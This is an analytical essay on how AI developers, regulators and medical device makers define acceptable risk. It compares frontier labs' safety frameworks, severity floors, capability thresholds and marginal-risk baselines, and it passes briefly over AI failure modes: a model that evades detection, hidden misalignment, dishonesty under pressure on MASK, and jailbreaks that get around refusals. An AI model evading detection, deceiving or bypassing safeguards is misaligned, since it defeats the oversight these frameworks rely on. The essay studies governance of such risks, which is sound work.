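# How organizations state an acceptable level of AI risk

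## What a statement of acceptable risk contains

An acceptable level of risk is the amount of possible harm that an organization will allow in exchange for the benefits of a technology. Aviation authorities, nuclear regulators, medical device makers and insurers have set such levels for decades. Developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, now face the same task, as do the governments that regulate them and the insurers that cover their customers. A developer that releases a model accepts some chance that it will help a criminal, give a dangerous answer or act against its instructions, whether or not the developer has written down how large a chance is too large. An organization's stated tolerance is the greatest risk it says it will accept, expressed in numbers or in words.

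Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Reducing risks, protecting people*, a 2001 document from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes risk from hazard. A hazard is a thing's intrinsic potential to cause harm, and a risk is the chance that the hazard will hurt someone in a particular way. For example, a model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus is a hazard, and how much risk it creates depends on who can use it, what else they would need and what obstacles they face.

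HSE also distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". Society tolerates a risk when it is willing to live with it for some benefit and trusts that someone is controlling it properly, but this does not mean everyone would agree to take it. Much writing on AI uses the two words interchangeably, so readers of any stated tolerance have reason to ask which one its author could defend.

### The six parts

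Suppose a company sells an AI system that recommends drug doses to hospital doctors, and announces that the risk is below one in a million. Nobody could check this claim, even though it sounds strict.

A limit of "one in a million" does not specify the harm, which might be death, lasting injury or any wrong dose. It also leaves out the unit of exposure, which can change the meaning greatly. Suppose the system answers 50 million requests a year about 2 million patients. One death per million requests would mean 50 deaths a year, while a yearly chance of one in a million for each patient would mean two. If the company means the yearly chance that its system kills anybody, the limit allows for deaths in only one year out of a million. The unit matters in the same way for hang-gliding. Lewis (2007), in *Risk Criteria*, a guide to the limits that oil, gas and chemical companies use, calculates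 that 116 flights in a year, or about two a week, add up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. The chance per flight is about one in 116,000.

Who is exposed matters too, because an average over all patients can hide a much higher risk to newborns or to people with failing kidneys. The level of confidence required also matters. The company's best estimate might be one in two million while its evidence is still compatible with one in 200,000. The company then meets the limit if a best estimate is enough, but not if it must be 95 percent sure.

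A complete statement of acceptable risk includes the harm, the people exposed, the unit of exposure, the limit, the confidence required and the party that decides. For example, it could read, "The chance that a wrong recommendation kills a patient must stay below one in a million per patient per year, in every age group, with 95 percent confidence. The national medicines regulator sets the figure and judges the evidence."

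Established industries come close to a complete statement of acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation rule that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. This rule specifies the harm, the limit and the unit. AI developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are specified model abilities that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds stand in for risk without giving the likelihood or severity of any harm.

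A statement of acceptable risk can easily leave out who should set the limit, because the organization writing it has usually assumed that role. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) discuss this question in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, drawing on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and society should set the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies have taken over both jobs. Their objection has force whatever the companies' motives, because an engineer can estimate how many deaths a system will cause, but measurement can't determine how many are acceptable. Lewis, writing from inside industry, similarly says that where no regulator has set a limit on large accidents,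 the choice depends largely on the company's values.

### Risk to one person and risk to many

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a particular exposed person dies or suffers harm. Societal risk is the yearly chance that a single event harms many people. An organization can hold individual risk constant while societal risk grows.

Two chemical plants could each expose 1,000 nearby residents to a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of being killed. One has small leaks that kill one resident a year on average. The other never leaks but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an explosion that kills all 1,000. Individual risk and the average number of deaths per year are the same for both plants, but only the explosion could destroy the town. HSE adds that such events damage trust in the regulator and the government, even where the precautions were very good.

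Engineers show societal risk on a graph called an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how many events per year engineers expect to kill N or more people. Each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten. The curve is cumulative, so an accident that kills 150 people counts towards both "10 or more" and "100 or more". A limit is a second line on the same graph, and the organization exceeds its limit wherever the curve rises above that line.

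Lewis draws such a line for an imaginary company that could not survive accidents with 10 or more deaths more often than once in 10 years, or with 100 or more deaths more often than once in 300 years. Extending the line gives a third point at 1,000 deaths. Here it is beside invented estimates for one company's operations:

| Deaths in a single event | Estimated frequency | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
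| 10 or more | once in 50 years | once in 10 years | within the limit |
| 100 or more | once in 500 years | once in 300 years | within the limit |
| 1,000 or more | once in 5,000 years | once in about 9,000 years | over the limit |

The company's estimated risk is well within the limit for ordinary disasters but exceeds it for the largest, because the limit falls more steeply than the company's curve. In the estimates, an accident ten times as deadly is ten times as rare, but the limit requires it to be about thirty times as rare. On a graph of this kind, the limit has a slope of roughly −1.5, and any slope steeper than −1 reflects a special aversion to large accidents.

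Lewis then divides the company's allowance among 30 facilities, so that each may have an accident with 10 or more deaths only once in 300 years. Without that step, each facility could meet the company's limit while the company as a whole exceeded it thirtyfold. He bases the company's limit on what the company could survive, which reflects the interests of shareholders, and the neighbours might well have set it lower. Regulators' limits also vary, and the national ones Lewis compares differ by a factor of more than 100.

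### Which risk the limit applies to

Many AI frameworks count only harms at or above a severity floor, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. On an F-N curve, a floor of 50 deaths leaves out everything to the left of N = 50. A floor keeps attention on disasters but excludes smaller harms, even when they add up to a large total. If a model contributed to a thousand separate incidents with ten deaths each, none of the 10,000 deaths would count against the limit.

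An organization also needs to specify whether a limit applies before or after safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or size of harm. The risk left once safeguards are in place is called residual risk. Suppose criminals would have a one-in-100 chance per year of causing a given disaster with an unprotected model, and safeguards stop 95 percent of those disasters. The residual risk is one in 2,000 per year. If the safeguards actually stop only 80 percent, it is one in 500, four times as high for the same model. Anyone who accepts a residual risk is therefore also accepting an estimate of how well the safeguards work.

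Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as existing tools or rival models. European transport regulation applies a similar principle, requiring a new system to be, overall, at least as good as the existing state of the art. Railways have a fairly stable baseline for this comparison, but AI developers do not. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. If each of ten successive releases adds 10 percent to the risk of the one before, each increase looks small, but the tenth release carries about 2.6 times the original risk. A developer can avoid this drift by fixing the baseline at a date, or by setting an absolute limit alongside the marginal one.

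### Where the limit comes from

A complete statement can still contain a number that can't be justified. Organizations mainly defend their numbers by comparing them with risks that people already accept, weighing costs against benefits, or appealing to established good practice.

The method of comparison owes most to Chauncey Starr's *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), which started from the premise that society had found acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and its accidental deaths by trial, error and correction. If so, the balances should be visible in statistics. Starr compared the risk of death in various activities with an estimate of what each was worth to the people involved. The public seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones, and to judge other risks against the risk of death from disease. The risk people would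 accept also seemed to grow with roughly the third power of the benefit, so that they would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of one death a year per 10,000 people, reasoning that people normally accept about that much risk in routine living.

Starr's numbers turned out to be fragile. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) fitted new curves to his data and found that voluntary risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit. After they dropped natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power, but that curve rested on only three points. The two curves crossed, which made any fixed ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk speculative. Starr's inputs were also uncertain. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year, while Otway and Cohen showed that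 another reasonable method gave about $100. They did not dispute that choice and control matter to people, and they noted that Starr had included proper warnings that later users ignored. Industrial limits today allow workers more risk than the public, but Lewis reports that the usual gap is a factor of ten, far less than a thousand.

The main objection to Starr is that people may put up with a risk without finding it acceptable, a problem that better calculations would not fix. People put up with risks because they do not know about them, cannot afford to avoid them or have no say. A miner who takes a dangerous job in a town with no other employer has not endorsed the accident rate. Comparing a new risk with existing ones can therefore give a sense of its scale, but does not show that people consent to it. In *How safe is safe enough* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members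 of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally considered current levels of risk unacceptably high. This small sample from one organization does not represent a country, and people can ask for more safety in a questionnaire without giving anything up. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the premise that society had already reached a balance it was content with through trial and error. The premise is even weaker for AI, because the public has had only a few years of trial and error with these systems and has not experienced the worst harms that developers worry about.

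A decision-maker can weigh costs and benefits without relying on past habits. They estimate what a safety measure would cost and what harm it would prevent, then require the measure if the prevented harm outweighs the cost. HSE points out that this method, used alone, sets no upper limit on risk, because a large enough benefit could justify exposing someone to almost any risk. Ziosi and colleagues consider the method poorly suited to frontier AI, where uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to measure.

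Relying on good practice takes less calculation, because an organization does what competent organizations in its field do and accepts whatever risk remains. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warns that demanding the best available controls everywhere can become absurd, as when a furniture maker must match the cleanliness of a medicines factory. In AI, good practice may instead require too little. Practices are new and experts disagree about them, so a developer can follow its peers faithfully and still have little idea how much risk remains.

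HSE's framework combines all three arguments. In June 2025, HSE said it was republishing the framework online and did not intend to change its principles. Other fields rely more on one argument than the others, and three of these fields have working methods that use numbers. Medical device regulators weigh a device's expected benefits against its harms, sometimes after asking patients how much risk they would accept for a given improvement. British safety law requires those who create a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Insurers put a price on the risk and limit the total they might have to pay if a single cause led to claims on many policies at once.

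## How AI companies and regulators state acceptable risk now

Developers of frontier models publish their positions on acceptable risk in safety frameworks, which describe the dangers a company watches for, the tests it runs and the safeguards it will add. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a framework.

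OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties, and the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own approach to the most serious risks. The other leading frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and xAI's framework (2026), which took effect on 30 June. None of these companies states a maximum acceptable probability for any disaster. They describe acceptable risk in other ways, and the table compares four of the documents.

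| Document | Harm that counts | Baseline for the model's added help | What makes the risk acceptable | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Governance Framework | more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | tools of 2021 (biological and chemical weapons) | residual risk "within acceptable levels" | OpenAI, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | tools of 2021 (biological and chemical weapons) | risks "sufficiently minimized" | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from the same group |
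| Anthropic | existential threats or destabilization of global systems | best AI models of 2023 (novel weapons) | benefits that justify the risks | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | "severe" harm, with no figure | a world without generative AI | residual risk at "an acceptable level" | an "appropriate governance function" |

### Capability thresholds

In the Governance Framework, OpenAI ranks models in three tiers for each of three dangers: cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For biological and chemical weapons, a Tier 1 model gives little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts. A Tier 2 model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, meaning help they could not have had with the tools of 2021. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop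 a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering work itself once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

The cyber tiers rise similarly, from helping with known methods of attack to independently finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. A fourth danger, harmful manipulation, has no tiers yet. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better way to address it than testing beforehand.

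Capability thresholds are easier to check than probabilities. A developer can test before release whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, but nobody can observe the yearly chance that the model will contribute to a pandemic. A threshold also gives the developer a reason to act before anyone is harmed.

The first weakness of these thresholds is their vague wording. Suppose 10 percent of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task without a model and 15 percent complete it with one. OpenAI's text does not make clear whether this help is "meaningful". Anthropic's threshold for the same danger depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and Google DeepMind's depends on whether the help results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Under any of these texts, two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same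 trial.

Another problem with OpenAI's tiers for loss of control is that each combines skill with stealth. In Tier 2, a model roughly equals a human expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. A model that outperformed experts but could not evade detection would not fit cleanly into any tier.

Test results can also leave it uncertain whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI describes its routine evaluations as proxies and treats one-time results as a lower bound on what a model can do. As a precaution, it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. Anthropic (2026) conceded on its policy page in February that ruling out that a model had crossed one threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

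Anthropic has since made the threshold for automated AI research more exact. A model can meet it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. At double the pace, two years of progress fit into one, and the combined effect grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

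In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, while according to a document from the previous day, its newest released model had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers both expected and observed progress.

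In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A company's models can cross a threshold while the risk is still low, and an outsider cannot tell from the crossing alone how much risk the company would accept.

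What a company must do after a model crosses a threshold matters more. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Tier 3 of OpenAI's Governance Framework describes the same abilities in the same words, but reaching it does not automatically halt development and is only one input to a later judgment. At its threshold for automated research, Anthropic promises ambitious security projects, full logs of its AI development and published reports with outside review, but says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own.

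### Severity floors

OpenAI's Governance Framework covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses in a single incident. The figures follow California law, which also counts serious injuries towards the 50. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls a harm severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is therefore at least 40 times as high for casualties and 200 times as high for financial losses.

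The company set the higher floor so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms. A floor also reduces disagreement, because people can agree that 600 deaths exceed 50 much more easily than they can agree on the chance of such an attack.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind name no figure, so they lose this advantage. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. Google DeepMind distinguishes "severe" from "significant" harm and has added a lower set of thresholds for significant harm, but it does not define the boundary between the two kinds of harm.

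Even an exact floor can be hard to apply, because it may be unclear what counts as one incident. Suppose criminals use a model to extort $5 million from each of 400 hospitals. The total loss of $2 billion is twice the floor if the attacks count as one incident, but each attack falls far below the floor if they count separately.

OpenAI's threshold of "more than 50 deaths" sets the minimum size of event it will consider, though it is easy to mistake for a limit on acceptable risk. OpenAI does not say whether it would accept one such event every ten years or every million years. On an F-N graph, it has marked a point on the horizontal axis but has not drawn the line that would show how often it would accept events of each size.

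### Marginal risk and its baselines

The baselines in the table are fixed, so a model cannot seem safer merely because competitors have caught up. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the best models of 2023, and Google DeepMind with no generative AI.

A company considers its competitors later, when it decides whether to release a model that has reached a threshold. Google DeepMind considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It may also judge a model's security adequate if that security matches what others apply to similar models.

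The estimate of how much risk a model adds can depend greatly on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack was 10 in 10,000 with the tools of 2021, and the first capable model without safeguards raises it to 20 in 10,000. A second developer then releases an equally capable model, which raises the chance only to 21 in 10,000 because most attackers who wanted such help already had it. The second developer has added 1 in 10,000 if the baseline includes the first model, but its model is as dangerous as the first if the baseline is the tools of 2021.

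Suppose five companies have each released such a model. Withdrawing any one model would barely reduce the risk, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is tiny, even though withdrawing all five would cut the risk by about half. A rule based only on marginal risk holds no company responsible for that half.

Anthropic defends comparing itself with competitors by arguing that one company's restraint could make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument depends on facts that vary from case to case, such as whether rivals would continue or slow down if a leader did. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in continuing.

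Anthropic has attached conditions to its use of the marginal risk argument. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk rivals' models already pose. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, must both explicitly approve the risk report.

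Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained or no longer believed it had a significant lead. Its stated tolerance therefore depends on how close its competitors are, so an outsider can't work out how much risk the company will accept without knowing what they are doing.

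### Limits on measured behavior

A company can also limit how often a model misbehaves in a test. xAI (2025) set two such limits in its framework, updated on 30 December 2025. It could release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, in a test that xAI developed with the biosecurity organization SecureBio. The model also had to be dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

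A test result can plainly violate these limits, which is an advantage they have over the capability thresholds. But it is hard to estimate harm from a test result, because models with the same refusal rate can pose different risks. If a model refuses 95 percent of the time and chance decides each attempt separately, a user who asks 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Another model with the same rate might always refuse 19 of 20 questions and always answer the other. Repeating a question then gains the user nothing, and the risk depends on how dangerous that one answer is.

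AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI also did not specify whether the limit applied to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. A rate measured without jailbreaks is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get from the model. The limit on dishonesty was loose under any interpretation, since a model that lied in 49 percent of the test cases would pass.

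xAI also did not state how confident it had to be that the true rate was below its 5 percent limit. If testers ask 200 restricted questions and the model answers five, the measured rate is 2.5 percent, but a test that small does not establish with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 5 percent. A usable limit of this kind would need to specify the number of questions, the effort testers put into jailbreaks, and the confidence required.

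xAI's current framework no longer includes either figure in its rules for accepting risk. xAI now says it considers "the scale and probability of harm" and whether its safeguards are sufficient, reviews "the risk tiers" for each danger and adds safety margins. The two sentences that describe this test match OpenAI's Governance Framework word for word. Unlike OpenAI, xAI does not set out the tiers when it describes its risks and how it accepts them. The earlier limits were crude, but an outsider could have told if xAI exceeded them.

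### Judgment by a committee

OpenAI's Governance Framework describes how the company decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for each of its four dangers except manipulation. It tests the model, compares the results with the framework's tiers, considers how well the safeguards work and allows a safety margin. If the residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced the risk to those levels. If the risk is within them, the company may deploy the model and records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

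The duty to write down those conditions is useful because it gives reviewers something to check later. But OpenAI puts no number on the acceptable level of risk. A model with a one in 100 chance per year of causing 50 deaths could pass under the text, and so could a model with a one in 100,000 chance. OpenAI specifies the harm and who decides, but its statement is incomplete because it omits the unit of exposure and the limit. It also asks for a safety margin, without giving a size, instead of a level of confidence. The Governance Framework is the public summary of a fuller document that OpenAI keeps for European regulators, so the company may have figures it does not publish.

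Google DeepMind's rule is shorter and nearly circular. A model that has reached none of the company's thresholds automatically counts as acceptable. A model that could help people do serious harm counts as acceptable for release if safeguards "have brought the residual risk of harm to an acceptable level" and the security around it is adequate. The company admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary that otherwise welcomes the latest changes, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

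Anthropic requires a report every three to six months that explicitly weighs risks and benefits. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses much of the risk in words. In one heading, it describes severe and pervasive hidden misalignment, meaning that a model has harmful aims across many situations, as "very unlikely". In another, it describes catastrophic harm from pervasive hidden misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

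Such phrases are hard to combine unless each has a fixed numerical range. One reader could reasonably take them to mean a 5 percent chance of harm and a 60 percent chance that it is mitigated, which gives a 2 percent chance of unmitigated harm. Another could reasonably take them to mean 1 percent and 80 percent, which gives 0.2 percent.

There are good reasons to use judgment rather than a fixed formula to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The evidence includes test scores, trials with human experts, attempts to break the safeguards and reports of misuse, and no accepted formula combines them. A formula would also tempt developers to satisfy it and ignore dangers it missed. But the people who make the judgment are also responsible for the company's revenue, and without a stated limit, nobody can show that they accepted too much risk.

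Outside review can reduce this problem. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive other data, and METR published its partial disagreement with Anthropic's reading of the evidence. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. The public still did not learn what level of risk either organization would have considered too high.

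### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, gives them a way to show they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define criteria for accepting each systemic risk, justify those criteria and explain how they will apply them.

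Under the Code, companies should normally set measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They may use other criteria where tiers do not suit the risk. They must allow a safety margin and must not proceed with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. These rules explain much of the vocabulary that OpenAI and xAI now share.

The Code thus requires companies to have an acceptance criterion but doesn't supply one. It names four dangers that every signatory must consider, including harmful manipulation, so OpenAI's lack of tiers for manipulation is a clear gap. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, shows how much of a framework the Code's structure alone can provide. METR filled in the required headings for an imaginary developer, partly with placeholders, and warned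 that it did not consider the result state of the art.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess it and reduce it. As xAI quotes the definition, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that evades its developer's or user's control, or a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight.

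The California legislature quantified the severity of a risk but described its probability only as "material". A developer could satisfy much of the law by publishing a very permissive framework and following it, though readers could see how permissive it was.

No federal law in the United States sets a limit on AI risk. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for AI legislation, but none of the bills on frontier AI before Congress had become law by early December.

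Companies have also influenced legislators. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the AI Act, the California law and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, tied each level of capability to the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The laws adopted the practice of writing such policies but left companies to set the acceptable level of risk.

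### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Outsiders can compare the criteria that companies write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) assesses the commitments in twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. These 65 criteria are adapted from practices in nuclear power, aviation and finance, on the reasoning that the public may expect similar assurance from AI companies.

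That standard is demanding, since those industries had decades of accidents to learn from, but it is the right comparison for checking whether a company has stated a tolerance at all. A total score is less useful for this because strength in one area can hide an omission in another. If a stated risk limit counted for a tenth of the score, for example, a company could score 90 percent without one.

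The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a newer assessment with a wider scope, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Reviewers graded companies in six domains. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five domains. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because of its broader set of evaluations and its work with external testers. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and it received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France. Mistral came last, although it is based in the region with the most developed AI regulation.

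OpenAI could rank first in risk assessment without naming a probability in its acceptance step because the reviewers rewarded the breadth of its testing. A company can measure a risk well without stating how much of it is acceptable. Anyone who uses such grades to choose a supplier or judge a developer will have to look up the acceptance rule separately.

### Using a risk limit to set the thresholds

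*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way to connect capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which directly specify how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

Koessler and her coauthors consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they address harm, which is what people care about, but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably. They therefore recommend that companies first define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about particular models. If estimates improve, risk thresholds should play a more direct part.

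Companies have good reason to estimate risk when they set capability thresholds rather than just before a launch, when the pressure to find a low number is greatest. At the earlier stage, a company has no finished model waiting for release, and outsiders have time to dispute its assumptions. Estimating early does not make the estimate itself reliable, however. If a company misjudges by a factor of 100 how much a certain ability raises the chance of an attack, the capability threshold it derives will be wrong too.

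The proposal also partly answers Ziosi and colleagues' complaint that capability thresholds are used as a proxy for risk without accounting for likelihood. A threshold derived from a risk limit does account for likelihood, and critics can question whether the company set it at the right level. Most current frameworks do not start from a risk limit. Google DeepMind comes close by defining its thresholds in terms of "additional expected harm", which combines probability with severity, but it does not specify an amount. OpenAI says it estimates probabilities but does not publish a limit to compare them with.

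### Who may set the limit

Supplying the missing number would raise the question of who should set it. Khlaaf and Myers West object to companies both measuring the risk and deciding how much of it the public must bear. Koessler and her coauthors are more willing to let companies define risk thresholds for now, but think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate parties to do so.

Anthropic writes that third parties would ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

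The case for letting companies set their own limits is that they already accept some risk each time they release a model, so the decision about how much is acceptable cannot wait. Developers also know their models better than any regulator does. A published limit, even a self-interested one, gives legislators, insurers and customers something to criticize.

However, the developer collects the revenue from a release, while many of the people exposed to a catastrophe would be neither its customers nor its shareholders. These people have not agreed to the risk and may not know about it, and the developer's better knowledge of the risk does not replace their consent.

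Much of the disagreement is about whether a company may treat the absence of a legal limit on risk as permission to set its own. If it may, the company's limit stands until a legislature replaces it. Otherwise, the limit is only a proposal, and the company must state it clearly enough for the public to reject it. A company can commit to accepting less risk than the law allows without anyone's consent, but it makes a larger claim when it calls the remaining risk acceptable to everyone exposed.

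Regulators have so far avoided setting an acceptable level of AI risk themselves. In aviation, the authority sets the figure and the manufacturer supplies evidence of meeting it. The EU Code gives both tasks to the company and lets the regulator examine the result. A regulator that wanted to set the level itself would have to defend a number in public, using the same poor estimates that companies have now.

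## Weighing risk against benefit, as medical device regulators do

Medical device regulators ask whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will use it, so the acceptable level of risk varies by device. They may accept a one in 100 chance of death from an implant that treats a crippling disease, and refuse a much smaller risk from a device that does little good. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes this judgment before the riskiest and most novel devices go on sale. By then the maker has usually done its own analysis under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices.

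### From hazard to residual risk

ISO 14971 prescribes a sequence of steps but no acceptable level of risk. The device maker writes its own criteria into a plan before assessing the risks, which makes the criteria harder to adjust later to fit the results. It then lists the device's hazards, works out how each could hurt someone, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

The imaginary AI system from earlier recommends drug doses to hospital doctors and answers 50 million requests a year about 2 million patients. One hazard is that it recommends a dose ten times too high. Suppose this happens once in 100,000 requests, doctors overlook one such error in ten, and one in 20 of the patients who get the overdose dies. Multiplying these rates gives one death per 20 million requests, or 2.5 deaths a year. Each patient's yearly chance of dying this way is 1.25 in a million.

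Next, the maker compares each estimate with its criteria. Many makers use a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other, and mark in advance which cells they will accept. If the maker of the dosing system has set a limit of one in a million per patient per year, it has to reduce this risk. A dose cap that stops 90 percent of the tenfold errors would lower the risk to about one in 8 million.

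The maker must also check whether a safeguard creates new hazards. The cap could block treatment for a cancer patient who has built up a tolerance to opioids and needs an unusually large dose. After addressing each hazard, the maker judges the residual risk of the whole device, because many small risks can each fall within a limit while their total exceeds it. Once the device is on sale, the maker collects reports of failures and corrects its estimates.

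Medical device makers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, as AI companies do. The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) acknowledges that anyone who applies the standard has to decide which risks are acceptable. But the FDA reviews those decisions, makes its own judgment of benefit and risk, and can keep the device off the market. No American regulator has the same power over a frontier AI model.

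### The European rule on cost

How far a maker must reduce a risk depends on where it sells the device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017) requires makers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The regulation defines this as far as they can without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. This definition makes no allowance for cost, whereas the British ALARP rule lets a company take cost into account.

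An older edition of ISO 14971 allowed device makers to stop reducing a risk once it was as low as reasonably practicable, taking economic considerations into account. When European standards bodies adopted that edition in 2012, they added annexes warning that this fell short of EU law, which did not allow economic considerations. The annexes also warned makers not to disregard a risk merely because they had classed it as negligible.

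There is a good argument for excluding cost. A maker that could leave out a safeguard because of its expense would be weighing its own money against a patient's life.

A maker can nearly always run another test or add another check, but if these make the device too expensive to sell, patients lose its benefits. The regulation eases this problem by requiring makers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which gives them and their assessors something to compare a device with.

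The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for the systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible", and the remaining risk must be one they judge acceptable. Developers have to define "acceptable" themselves, as they do under the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

For a chatbot, lost benefit would often limit risk reduction before cost did. A model that refuses every question about medicines will never recommend an overdose, but a parent could not use it to find out whether a child has swallowed a dangerous number of tablets.

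### What the FDA weighs

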